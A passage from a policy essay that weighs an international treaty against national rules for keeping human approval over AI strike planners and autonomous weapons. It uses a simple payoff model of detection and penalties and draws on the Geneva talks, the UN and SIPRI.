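Each state does better by dropping human approval, whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 they would get by keeping it. A treaty can change this if it penalises cheating. Let *d* be the chance of detection and *L* the loss to a state that is caught. A state that cheats while its rival complies gets 4 − *dL* on average, so it does better by complying when 4 − *dL* < 3, or *dL* > 1. If *L* is 5, a detection rate above 20 per cent is enough, so even imperfect checks could support an agreement.

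The 4 is an assumption, however, and may be too high for many planned strikes. If wrongful strikes and attacks on a state's own troops outweigh the time saved, a state that drops approval while its rival keeps it might score only 2.5. Each state would then prefer to keep approval as long as it expected its rival to do the same, and credible national rules might be enough. This is a serious possibility because the evidence that human approval slows planned operations is weak. It is much less plausible for missile defence, where seconds matter.

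Supporters of a treaty also argue that existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, not on machines, as In den Bosch told Reuters (carried by ThePrint). Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. They are partly right, since a commander who adopts an AI planner's target list already has a duty to verify it. A new treaty could specify what the commander must be able to see and how long a check should take, which existing law leaves to judgment.

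A treaty would also be harder to undo than a national policy. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's restrictions on AI by signing a memorandum in June, while a state that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice, and its allies and rivals can respond. The UN human rights office fears that autonomous weapons aimed at people will reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such groups would ignore a treaty, but a ban on making and transferring the weapons could restrict their supply. The paragraph the chair removed in September addressed this.

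National rules are quicker to make and more exact. A government can inspect its own planning systems, test its own officers and punish breaches of its own orders without the consent of 127 other states. It can also set requirements when it buys a system. In March, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI told delegates that this stage is an opportunity to put legal duties into practice. An international text that needs every state's consent may end up weak, and governments may then treat meeting it as sufficient.

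The Geneva mandate covers autonomous weapons, so over the next two years governments will have to rely mainly on national rules to control AI planners that only propose actions. Governments could help each other by publishing these rules, including how many people approve strikes and what evidence they must see. A treaty would be most useful for autonomous weapons that target people, because these can spread to countries and groups with no rules of their own.
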